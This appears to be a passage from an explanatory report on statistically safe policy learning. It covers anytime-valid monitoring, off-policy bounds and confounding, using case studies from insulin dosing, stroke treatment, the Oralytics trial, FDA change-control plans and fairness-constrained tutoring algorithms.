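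Checking one candidate repeatedly causes a similar problem. A doctor who sees a promising but inconclusive interval will naturally want another month of data. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the final number of records then depends on the results so far, while an ordinary interval is valid only for a number fixed in advance. Each additional check increases the risk that the estimate crosses the threshold by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies of two groups with no real difference and checked the results of each study 100 times. Stopping at the first result below the 5% threshold produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

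### Evidence as a running bet

An e-process lets a clinic check its results every day. It is the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the baseline causes low blood sugar on 20% of days, and the clinic tries the candidate under supervision. The clinic wants to reject the hypothesis that the candidate causes low blood sugar on at least 20% of days.

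1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money.
2. Before each day, the program fixes the odds. Here, a day without a low multiplies the money by 1.125 and a day with a low halves it.
3. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is exactly 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average.
4. The clinic rejects the hypothesis if the money ever reaches 20.

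If the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the money ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. If every gambler stops on reaching 20, fair bets can't raise their average above the initial 1 unit. Because no gambler can owe money, the average would exceed 1 if more than 5% of them reached 20. The limit holds however often the clinic checks, so it can check twice a day and stop or continue at any point. The threshold for any other δ is 1/δ.

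If the candidate causes lows on 5% of days, the money typically reaches 20 after about 39 days. With no lows, it takes 26 days. An ordinary test fixed at 14 days would also reject the hypothesis if there were no lows, so being able to check the results at any time adds 12 days in this case. A bolder gambler could multiply the money by 1.25 on each good day and reach 20 in 14 days, but would lose everything at the first low. The program may change the odds from day to day as it learns, as long as it sets them before seeing each day's outcome. Poorly chosen odds slow the test down but do not make it less safe. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value procedure had false positives in 2.2% of studies, below its limit of 5%.

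### Off-policy bounds that hold at every moment

The clinic can also place such bets while the old policy is still choosing the doses. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, bet on importance-weighted rewards for single decisions. In its simplest form, each record multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(w × r − v)

Here r is the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, w is the importance weight, λ is the size of the bet and v is a guess at the candidate's performance. If v is right, w × r averages v and the bet is fair. With v at 0.6 and λ at 0.3, a reward of 1 multiplies the money by 1.3 if its weight is 1.6 and by 0.94 if its weight is 0.4.

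In principle, the program runs a bet against every possible v and discards each value whose gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The remaining values form an interval, and with probability at least 1 − δ it contains the true performance at every moment. Karampatziakis and colleagues use these intervals in a method they call gated deployment. The old policy stays in use and collects data, and the candidate replaces it as soon as the data reject the hypothesis that the old policy is better.

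Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the bounds to a logging policy that learns as it runs. The width of their bounds depends on how much the weighted rewards vary, not on the largest possible weight. This helps when, for example, a small high-risk group receives a new treatment only one time in a thousand, so a few records have a weight of 1,000 while most have a weight of 5.

Their bounds also hold when performance changes for outside reasons, but they then cover the average performance so far. Like the stationary test, they can therefore favour a declining candidate that is already worse than the baseline. SPIN forecasts performance, but its intervals are not valid at every moment. A clinic treating a patient whose condition changes needs forecasts with intervals that are valid at every moment, which neither method provides.

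*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses the same bounds to find the best of several policies. Each of the m policies gets a failure probability of δ/m. The program drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound, and it stops when one policy is left. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops the best one.

Continuous monitoring needs fewer records mainly because researchers don't have to guess the size of the difference in advance. In simulations with ten policies, Molitor calculated how many records a fixed-size study would need to find the best policy 90% of the time, given a planned gap between the top two. Continuous monitoring used about 20% fewer records when the true gap was 25% larger than planned, and 60 to 80% fewer when it was two to three times as large. The reduction would be much smaller if the planned gap were correct.

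Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on misinformation in which 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria received one of seven interventions or none. The method ruled out two interventions after about 1,000 users and "no intervention" after about 13,000. The early eliminations would have spared many later users a poor intervention, but three interventions remained at the end, so the study would not have stopped early with a single winner. The analysis assumes that each intervention's effect stays constant, which Molitor notes may not hold as novelty wears off.

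A clinic that would rather wait until an experiment ends can ask the simpler question of whether any new policy is enough of an improvement to justify switching. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates the gap between the best available policy and the baseline from data that a learning system collected. Such data can bias standard estimates because the system gradually stops trying the options that look worse. The paper's confidence interval is approximate and does not account for checking the results repeatedly.

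### Testing the simulator against the patients

A correct safety test can still mislead if its assumptions stop being true. Much of the evidence for these algorithms in diabetes comes from a simulator, so it is useful to check whether real patients still behave like simulated ones. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) turns this check into an e-process.

Each day, the program takes a patient's real record and runs the simulator 16 times for the same patient and treatment. A classifier trained on earlier days scores all 17 records by how much they look like real ones. The program then multiplies the gambler's money by 17 times the real record's share of the total score. If the simulator is right, the real record is like any other draw, so its share averages 1/17 and the bet is fair. If the real record scores 3 and each simulated one scores 1, the multiplier is 17 × 3/19, or about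 2.7. A bad classifier makes the monitor slower to detect a problem but does not cause extra false alarms.

The test case was a simulated trial of five insulin-dosing strategies in three stages, with 150 participants and 300 participant-days. After each of the first two stages, the trial dropped strategies that were doing badly and moved their participants to the best remaining one. To measure false alarms, Bortolato let the simulator itself play the part of the patients, so that every alarm was false:

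| Monitor | Trials with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Simulator starts from each patient's current state | 2% |
| t-test repeated after every participant-day | 46% |
| Classifier's estimate used directly as the bet | 47% |
| Simulator ignores the patient's history | 95% |
| Simulator ignores history and assigned treatment | 100% |

The simulator that ignored history was wrong about almost every patient after the first day, because earlier meals and doses still affected them, sometimes from a treatment they no longer received. The monitor correctly detected this mismatch, but it came from how Bortolato had set up the comparison, not from a fault in the model of the body. Anyone who monitors a deployed system could make the same mistake.

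The valid monitor also detected changes quickly. When every patient's insulin sensitivity was 25% lower than the simulator assumed, it raised an alarm after a median of four participant-days. In another version, patients on two intensive strategies ate an unannounced snack at bedtime. The monitor detected this in 99% of trials, after a median of 32 participant-days. The snack protected patients on one of those strategies from low blood sugar at night, so that strategy remained until the end of 93% of trials instead of 27%. An ordinary comparison of the treatments would have counted this as success, even though the benefit depended on a habit that patients could drop.

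These results are optimistic for real patients in one respect, because the monitor had access to each simulated patient's exact internal state. A clinic would have to estimate that state from glucose readings and insulin records, and small errors in the estimate would accumulate. If they increased the gambler's money by just 1% per observation, a false alarm could come after about 300 observations, the length of this trial.

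### Harm before the alarm

Monitoring finds harm only after it has started. Suppose the deployed settings cause lows on 5% of days, and a change in the patient raises this to 20%. The best bet against "at most 5%" multiplies the money by 4 on a day with a low and by about 0.84 on other days. If the change comes on the first day of monitoring, the money typically reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 21 days. By then the patient has had about four lows instead of one, which would be far too many if the event were a coma.

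A late change takes even longer to detect. After 100 ordinary days, the gambler has lost nearly everything, and the alarm would typically come about 89 days after the change. The program can shorten this delay by keeping most of the money in reserve and starting a new bet each month with a twelfth of the original amount. A bet that starts at the time of the change has to grow 240-fold to bring the total to 20 times the original amount, which takes about 39 days. The yearly chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

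The clinic can also set a lower threshold for alarms than for deployments. Lowering the alarm threshold from 20 to 10 raises the limit on false alarms to 10% but cuts the typical delay for an immediate change from 21 days to 16 or 17. This is often worthwhile, because a false alarm usually loses only part of an improvement.

No alarm threshold lets the monitor detect simulator errors for actions the system never takes. Bortolato points out that the monitor tests the simulator only under the treatments patients actually receive, so a clinic can't use the absence of alarms to justify a candidate policy that doses differently.

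### Going back to the baseline

An alarm needs a planned response, which should depend on what the monitor tested. If the data show that the deployed policy causes more lows than the clinic allows, the program can restore the baseline at once and let a doctor investigate afterwards. An alarm showing only that the simulator is wrong does not establish that any treatment is unsafe. Bortolato would report such an alarm to the trial's data monitoring committee. For a deployed calculator, a sensible equivalent would be to stop further updates and call in the doctor, but keep the current settings unless there is separate evidence of harm.

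The baseline may be no safer than the policy it replaces. In Bortolato's simulation, the drop in insulin sensitivity affected every strategy, including the control, so returning to the control would not have restored the expected results. The same is true of a first prescription for a child whose insulin needs have since doubled. The original safety argument treated the baseline as acceptable by definition, which is harder to justify the longer nobody uses or checks it.

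Feng and colleagues warn that when the ranking of versions changes frequently, past data do not show which one is better now, and they recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before relying on their methods. To check the baseline directly, the system has to keep using it some of the time. A recommender with 10,000 visits a day could use the baseline for 1% of them and collect 100 new records daily. A calculator that used the old settings on one day in ten would have only nine such days in a quarter, too few to detect anything but a drastic change.

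For a single patient, the better safeguard is to update the baseline regularly. At each appointment, the doctor can decide which settings would be acceptable if the program had to stop learning that day. Those settings become the baseline policy, which the program returns to if there is an alarm. They need not be the original prescription or the latest learned settings. If an alarm comes between appointments and the stored settings are already out of date, the program should alert the doctor as well as switch, because switching alone may leave the patient no better off.

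## Medicine: simulation, patient records and live trials

The best demonstration that a safety test can protect a patient is still the 2019 insulin experiment, which used a simulated patient. Hospital records are harder to learn from than simulations because they rarely contain every reason for a treatment. A few learning systems have made decisions for real people, but their designers relied on safeguards other than this kind of test.

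### The 2019 insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. They chose one of its ten virtual adults and randomly varied the size and timing of meals. Each one-day episode used new settings drawn uniformly from the doctor's ranges. On average, these settings left the patient with low blood sugar (70 mg/dL or less) for about 1% of the day, or 15 minutes.

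Two learners received the same records and chose among the same 27 alternatives. Each alternative drew its settings from a quarter of the area that the doctor allowed. The standard learner estimated the return of every alternative with importance sampling and picked the highest. The return penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high, so this learner's objective also discouraged lows. The Seldonian learner made the same estimates, but it could pick only an alternative that passed a t-test showing, at δ = 5%, that low blood sugar would not get worse. The researchers ran 200 trials with each amount of data, from five days to a year.

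Even with little data, the standard learner changed the settings every time, and it often made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian learner didn't make it more common in any trial. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of records and always found one with five months. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 5% would get through 200 trials without a failure only about once in 28,000 attempts, so the Seldonian learner's true rate for this patient was almost certainly below 5%.

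The standard learner also became safe eventually, with a failure rate below 5% from about 75 days of data onward. At about the same point, the Seldonian learner began to change the settings frequently. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside. But they could identify the 75-day point only because they simulated the same patient 200 times. A doctor with a single 75-day record would not know whether this patient needed 75 days of data or 200, but could use the safety test to judge whether the record was sufficient.

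The experiment also used a second simulated patient as a model, which made the importance-weighted estimates more precise. The model was useless for choosing a dose directly, because the best settings for the second patient would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the first. Without the model, the Seldonian learner made harmful changes more often, though still well under 5% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues varied the problem in further runs of 32 trials each. When they prohibited any increase in high blood sugar, all 27 alternatives either broke the limit or lowered the return, and the algorithm correctly returned No Solution Found every time. When they started from much worse settings, it reduced both low and high blood sugar. They then repeated the experiment on all ten virtual adults with four definitions of harm, and failures stayed well below 5%. Thirty-two trials are few for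 checking a 5% limit, but the same result across ten patients is more convincing than any single run.

The virtual adults did not exercise, and their bodies did not change over the year. When insulin sensitivity drifted in SPIN's diabetes simulation, violations were near 5% instead of zero. Thomas and colleagues write that neither of their learners is ready for clinical use and recommend more realistic simulations first, with physical activity and a calculator that tracks earlier doses.

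### When the record leaves out the reason

The simulation drew the calculator's settings at random from a known range, whereas doctors choose treatments for reasons that are not always recorded. If an unrecorded reason also affects the outcome, this hidden confounding can make the treatment look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a hospital uses a standard treatment and an intensive one. Half the patients are frail, which doctors can see at the bedside but do not write down. Doctors give the intensive treatment to 80% of robust patients and to 20% of frail ones. These are the recovery rates:

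| Treatment | Robust patients | Frail patients | Everyone who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| Standard | 90% | 50% | 58% |

The intensive treatment is 5 points worse for both groups. In the records it looks 19 points better, because most of the people who received it were robust.

Now suppose an algorithm tests a policy of giving everyone the intensive treatment. Half of all patients received it, so each of them gets an importance weight of 2, and the estimated recovery rate is 77%. The true rate would be 65%, which is below the hospital's current 67.5%. This is what a safety test with 95% bounds would typically do:

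| Records | Lower bound, intensive for everyone | Upper bound, current policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 75% | No Solution Found |
| 10,000 | 75% | 68% | intensive for everyone |

The harmful policy fails the safety test with 100 records because the interval is wide, but passes with 10,000 because the interval is narrow. The bounds allow for the noise in a limited sample, and more records reduce that noise without moving the estimate any closer to 65%. Collecting more data, the usual advice after No Solution Found, would therefore make the harmful policy more likely to pass.

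The hospital can deal with this by using a range instead of a single estimate. If it assumes that every patient's true chance of receiving the intensive treatment was between 20% and 80%, then an observed rate of 77% is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 86%. A test that used the bottom of that range would keep the current policy. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the narrowest such range that the data and the assumption allow when decisions continue indefinitely.

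The range widens quickly when a patient receives a series of treatments. If each recorded probability is wrong by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction, the weight of a ten-decision episode is wrong by a factor of 2.6. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even slight confounding at every decision can heavily bias an estimate. They get more useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor affected only one decision. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that in some settings no method can recover a policy's true value, however many records there are. For those settings they compute the lower bound that a safety test needs.

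All these methods require someone to set a limit on how strong the hidden influence could be, and no one can check that limit against the records. A doctor may know that frailty affects the choice of treatment but not whether 80% is the right limit.

### A gain in stroke treatment that disappeared

A large study of Korean stroke patients shows that positive results from patient records can be fragile. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used data on 44,894 people from 20 hospitals to learn which of six drug strategies to use to prevent further clots. One strategy combined two antiplatelet drugs, and another combined an anticoagulant with a statin. The study tested five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward definitions, but not every combination. The main reward was based on a disability score, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke.

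Importance sampling was unusable because the learned policy's choices differed so much from the doctors' that the weighted records were only as informative as about 94 patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the reward that would follow each treatment if the policy made all the later choices. A gain of 0.167 corresponds to one point on the disability scale. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true gain were zero.

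| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus the score predicted at admission | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, with an early-worsening penalty corrected in the same way | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
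| Disability at one year, minus the score predicted at admission | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The 95% interval for the second estimate ran from +0.006 to +0.014, so the policy would have passed a high-confidence safety test. The estimate also passed a common check for hidden confounding. The check's approximate calculation showed that an unrecorded factor would have needed an extremely strong link with both the treatment and the outcome, a risk ratio of about 18, to explain the gain away. Yet the gain became indistinguishable from zero after Rhee corrected the reward for how sick patients were on arrival.

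Rhee argues that the raw disability score mostly reflects the severity of the original stroke, and that the evaluation wrongly counted this as a benefit of treatment. The records included severity, so this problem differs from the one in the frailty example. But a prediction made at admission does not depend on the treatment, so subtracting it lowers the true value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the true gap between any given policy and the doctors unchanged. If the estimated gap shrinks anyway, the evaluation model made errors or the estimates were noisier than their p-values suggest. The program also learned a new policy for each reward, which may account for some of the change. Any of these explanations makes the original gain hard to trust.

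The results show signs of noise. Each p-value comes from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients, but the t-test treats the evaluations as independent. When Rhee corrected only the final disability score and left the early-worsening penalty unchanged, the estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, a change larger than the original gain.

Other analyses support the sceptical reading. A direct comparison of treatments in 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes. Rhee estimates that the correction could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, but restoring it would raise the gain only to about +0.0045, less than 3% of one point on the disability scale. There may have been little to gain, since more than 80% of the patients with an irregular heartbeat for whom guidelines recommend anticoagulants already received them. The result therefore does not rule out larger gains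 where care is less consistent.

### Insulin after heart surgery

A 2025 study of insulin dosing has a more encouraging result. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a program called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients. It recommends hourly insulin doses for the first day after the operation. They also used fitted Q-evaluation, and these are the estimated returns with their 95% intervals:

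| Patients | GLUCOSE | Treating clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 920 from the same database | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) |
| 649 from a different database | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

Part of GLUCOSE's lead in the first row is probably luck, because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on those same 920 patients. The lead was 0.39 instead of 1.29 on the 649 patients in the second row, who were not used to choose the model. Differences between hospitals may also explain some of the drop. Even so, the bottom of GLUCOSE's interval is above the top of the clinicians', which would satisfy SPIN's rule for replacing a baseline.

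Confounding is probably less severe here than in the stroke study, because blood sugar responds to insulin within hours, while disability after three months depends heavily on damage that occurred before treatment began. But it could still matter. In the tenth of cases where GLUCOSE's doses differed most from the clinicians', average blood sugar in the first database was 142 mg/dL, and clinicians gave 5.9 units where GLUCOSE would have given 1.8. The larger doses may have been mistakes, or the clinicians may have known that the patients were about to eat.

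Desman and colleagues also asked clinicians to judge the doses, using 20 patients' records. First, two senior endocrinologists (specialists in hormones, including insulin) wrote down the doses they would have given. They could see the whole day, including how blood sugar responded, while GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour. GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units in the first database and 1.90 in the second. The doses patients actually received differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 1.97 and 2.24 units.

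Next, six other clinicians chose doses with the same benefit of hindsight. The senior intensive-care doctors' doses were slightly closer to the endocrinologists' than GLUCOSE's were, and those of the junior doctors and nurse practitioners were further away, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Finally, another two senior doctors rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans as good as the human plans or better.

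This review is valuable because it does not depend on the reward estimates. A program that had learned to exploit an error in the evaluation model would probably have proposed some doses that looked strange to an expert. But the reviewers used the same records as the program, so they could not see unrecorded reasons for a dose. Twenty patients are too few to reveal a rare dangerous recommendation, and no patient received the doses GLUCOSE recommended.

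### Oralytics: decisions for real people

A program can remove hidden confounding by choosing between treatments at random and recording the probabilities it used. If a coin toss had decided who got the intensive treatment in the hospital example, frail and robust patients would have received it equally often, and the treatment's recorded recovery rate would have been close to the true 65%. Randomizing is easiest to justify when neither option is dangerous, as when a program decides whether to send a reminder to a patient's phone.

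Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. Twice a day, about an hour before the person usually brushes, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe the app's first trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The trial ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. An electric toothbrush recorded how well they brushed.

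The algorithm's inputs are the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they have had lately and whether they opened the app the day before. Its reward is based on the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, with an adjustment for the effect of a prompt on later behaviour. The algorithm uses these data to estimate how likely a prompt is to help, then sets the probability of sending one based on that estimate. The probability changes smoothly with the estimate, so a repeat of the trial is more likely to end with a similar policy.

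Each person provides data from only 140 decisions, so the designers used one model for all participants, which the program updated every Sunday. They had tested this choice before the trial in simulations based on earlier studies. One of those studies, described in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, followed 32 people for 28 days.

The trial's rules required the researchers to register the algorithm in advance, and changing it by hand would have made the results hard to interpret. They therefore planned what the software would do if something broke:

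- If a phone could not get the latest schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had received. To make this possible, the program drew up a schedule every morning for all of the person's remaining days.
- If the program could not draw up a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%.
- If new data were missing or malformed, the program left them out of the weekly update.

The trial needed all three. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time. This affected 23 or 24 people a day, whose phones continued with the stored schedules. A separate fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

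These precautions also protect the later analysis, because randomisation removes hidden confounding only if researchers know the probabilities actually used. A person who did not open the app kept an older schedule, with probabilities from an older policy, so an analyst who assumed the newest policy would use the wrong weights.

### What the Oralytics results show

Trella and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had learned anything or had only followed chance patterns. They built a simulator from the trial data and used it to rerun the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in a given situation. For 16 situations, they compared the algorithm's estimates from the real trial with its estimates from the reruns.

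The algorithm learned that a prompt helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and the reruns rarely produced this pattern by chance. It also learned that prompts did not help in the morning for engaged people who already brushed for about 100 seconds. For poor brushers who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, the algorithm's estimate for the morning rose steadily through the trial, but the same rise often appeared in reruns where prompts had no effect, so it is weak evidence that the prompts helped.

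The researchers also used the simulator to check their decision to share one model across people. Average brushing time was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. The difference is small, though too large to be simulation noise.

These results don't show how much the prompts improved brushing, which Trella and colleagues left to a separate planned analysis. Other researchers can also use the randomised records to study new questions. For example, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses them to study when an app should send its prompts. In the trial, prompt times depended on when people said they usually brushed, and the program never updated those times, so someone whose routine changed would have kept getting prompts at the wrong time.

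The records could also support a high-confidence test of a new prompting policy. The 72 participants with usable data supplied about 10,000 decisions with known probabilities. But one person's decisions are closely related, so the test would have to treat each person as one independent unit. Even 72 overstates the number of independent units, because the shared model made each person's prompts depend partly on how others had responded.

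### Did any live trial use a safety test?

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards in Oralytics and in a second trial, MiWaves. MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 and sent prompts to 122 people aged 18 to 25 to help them reduce their cannabis use. Its algorithm updated every day.

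In both trials, the most serious alarms were for unreasonable numbers of prompts and probabilities outside a permitted range. Neither problem occurred, but more ordinary ones did. When the MiWaves researchers removed some fraudulent participants, the change was not passed on to the learning algorithm, and one person received a decision meant for another. The computer also ran out of memory, and the algorithm then restarted with its last working policy.

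These safeguards catch faults in the software. The published designs do not include a high-confidence test that a new policy must pass before it replaces the old one. The monitoring paper also explicitly excludes statistical problems, such as a change in conditions, from its definition of a learning failure. The algorithm could therefore work as designed and still adopt a slightly worse policy.

This seems a reasonable choice for toothbrushing prompts, because a bad week of prompts does little harm and a test strict enough to be informative might have blocked every update in a 70-day trial. It would be much harder to defend for insulin dosing. No medical trial published by late 2026 appears to have required a Seldonian test before each update, so the evidence that such tests protect patients still comes from simulators.

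The next Oralytics trial should show whether the app helps, but it will not fill this gap. It was due to start in January 2026 with 230 participants and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's trial directory page, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Veeva's directory page, *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, lists the main outcome as the change in brushing over 19 weeks. One group gets the app's full coaching, including feedback and small incentives, and the other gets traditional instruction and standard feedback. A better result in the first group would therefore not show how much the learning algorithm contributed.

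### How the US regulator treats updates

A company selling a learning calculator might also have to file a new FDA application when the calculator updates itself, because some changes to an approved medical device require one. Filing for every update would defeat the purpose of a system that adjusts itself every few months.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a way around this for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts. For an insulin calculator, a manufacturer might fill them in like this:

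| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The two settings may move within the range that the patient's doctor has named. |
| Method for developing, validating and making the changes | The program tests one candidate on held-out days at δ = 5% and keeps the current settings if it fails. |
| Assessment of the impact | Fewer lows may come with more highs, as in the 2019 experiment. |

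Under both the plan and the safety test, the developer should commit to the rule for accepting a change before seeing the data that will decide it. Both also limit which changes are possible. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-control duties, and that some modifications still require a new submission.

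But the guidance does not set one failure probability for all devices. The manufacturer proposes what to measure, how much evidence is enough and which earlier version a change has to beat, and the FDA decides whether the plan is acceptable. A plan could rely on a Seldonian test, or on a simple comparison of averages if the reviewers found that adequate. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is also not legally binding.

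A δ that one patient would accept may be too large for a regulator responsible for all patients. If 10,000 people use the calculator and each device runs one test at δ = 5%, the guarantee allows up to 500 harmful changes on average per round of updates. A widely used device might therefore need either a much smaller δ, which would require more data from each patient, or a second check on how all patients with updated calculators are doing.

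Few companies have used these plans so far. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that looked at devices from 2023 to 2025. The researchers found that most manufacturers of AI devices had no such plan, which they call a "missed opportunity".

The rules seem to have changed little in 2026. *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*, an April 2026 guide for device makers from the law firm Maynard Nexsen, still treated the change control guidance as a central part of the FDA's framework for medical AI. The FDA's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, includes final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

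## Tutoring and recommendation: protecting groups and second measures

A bad hint wastes a minute or two of a student's time and a bad recommendation loses a website a click, so schools and companies can test policies on real people much more freely than clinics can. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes online science courses that gave students randomly chosen help after a wrong answer. On one biology question, two of the four kinds of help were worse than none. About 1,900 students received them, which led to roughly 100 extra wrong answers on the second attempt. Those errors are much less harmful than 100 episodes of low blood sugar would be.

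The more serious danger in these fields is harm that doesn't show up in the average, such as a lesson that confuses a minority of students or a ranking that gets more clicks but leaves people less satisfied. A safety test can detect this harm only if someone has specified the group or measure to check and there is enough data on it.

### A tutorial that misled women

In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), Metevier and colleagues introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for problems with one decision per person, such as which tutorial to show. To test it, they taught people an invented arithmetic operation that divides the first number by ten, rounds up, and multiplies the result by the second, so that 16 and 4 give 8. Each person read one tutorial and then answered ten questions.

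One tutorial explained the operation in computer code with worked examples, and another gave a deliberately convoluted explanation. A third gave men a straightforward definition and women an incorrect one. The first experiment had 1,988 participants and used only the two tutorials that were the same for everyone. The second added the biased tutorial, for a total of 1,403 women and 1,178 men, and reweighted the records to imitate a population that was 80% male.

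The reweighting matters because the smaller a group is, the less its losses lower the average. Suppose men score 9 out of 10 with the biased tutorial and women score 1, while everyone scores 7 with a fair one. In a class with equal numbers of men and women, the biased tutorial averages 5, so a learner that maximises the average score would choose the fair one. In a class that is 80% male, the biased tutorial averages 7.4, and the same learner would give it to everyone.

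RobinHood lets the user add a limit for each group, such as a rule that women's expected score must not fall below its present level. It searches for a candidate policy on 40% of its training data and runs the safety test on the other 60%. Metevier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm returns fair policies with high probability. Across their applications, which also included loans and criminal justice records, it did not exceed the acceptable failure rate (5% in a loan experiment) and returned a policy once it had a reasonable amount of data.

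The biased tutorial's harm was easy to detect, since a student who learns the wrong definition will get nearly every question wrong. The tutorial added 593 people to the study, but only about 150 of them were women whose answers would be used in the safety test. If scores vary by about 3 points from person to person, 150 answers give a margin of error of 0.4 points. That is easily small enough to detect the effect of an incorrect definition, but not of a tutorial that lowers women's scores by a fifth of a point.

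In another loan experiment, the ordinary algorithms soon became fair too, because the policy that earned the most approved men and women at similar rates. The safety test protects a group only when the policy that is best on average is bad for that group, and nobody knows in advance whether it will be.

### What should be equal?

Requiring equal results across groups is not always sensible. Metevier and colleagues give the example of a personal finance tutorial for people in Maryland and Mississippi, judged by participants' finances the following year. Average income in Maryland was nearly twice that in Mississippi, and no tutorial could close that gap. They suggest comparing the result in each state with the best result that any available tutorial could achieve there, and requiring both states to come within, say, 10% of it.

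A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected to the paper's use of the word "fair". The reviewer argued that the algorithm ensures that a model has certain statistical properties, and that fairness measures are just one use for it. That seems right, and the same objection applies to the word "safe". The algorithm can guarantee that a gap in scores stays below half a point, but a school still has to judge whether a gap of that size is acceptable.

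A limit on a gap also needs more data than a limit on one average. RobinHood accepts almost any formula the user enters, because it bounds each quantity in the formula separately and then combines the worst cases. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have used a tutorial, both groups have the same average score, and scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. With δ at 5%, the margins are about 0.24 points for the men and 0.48 for the women, which gives an upper bound of 0.71 on the gap. Bounding the difference directly would give 0.46. If a school set the limit at half a point, RobinHood's method would return No Solution Found, while the direct bound would allow a new tutorial.

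*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) makes the related criticism that RobinHood's search method and high-probability guarantee make it hard to use on large data sets and may force a severe trade-off between performance and fairness. Tighter bounds would solve part of this problem, but they would not add data for a small group, such as the women in a course that has only 200 of them.

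### Trials of reinforcement-learning tutors

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials, in which high-school students in Taipei studied Python from January to June 2025. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, a learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

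The algorithm keeps a set of estimates of how much a student knows at the start, how much they could eventually master and how fast they learn. After each problem, a language model counts the student's serious attempts and assesses their conversation with the chatbot, and the algorithm uses both results to update its estimates. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one with the best predicted result and assigns the first problem in that sequence.

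Students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", but that conversion deserves some scepticism because the course lasted only five months. Their analysis suggests that the gain came from greater engagement with the practice problems. According to The Hechinger Report, students new to Python gained more than experienced students, who did just as well with the fixed sequence. Students from less selective schools also seemed to benefit more.

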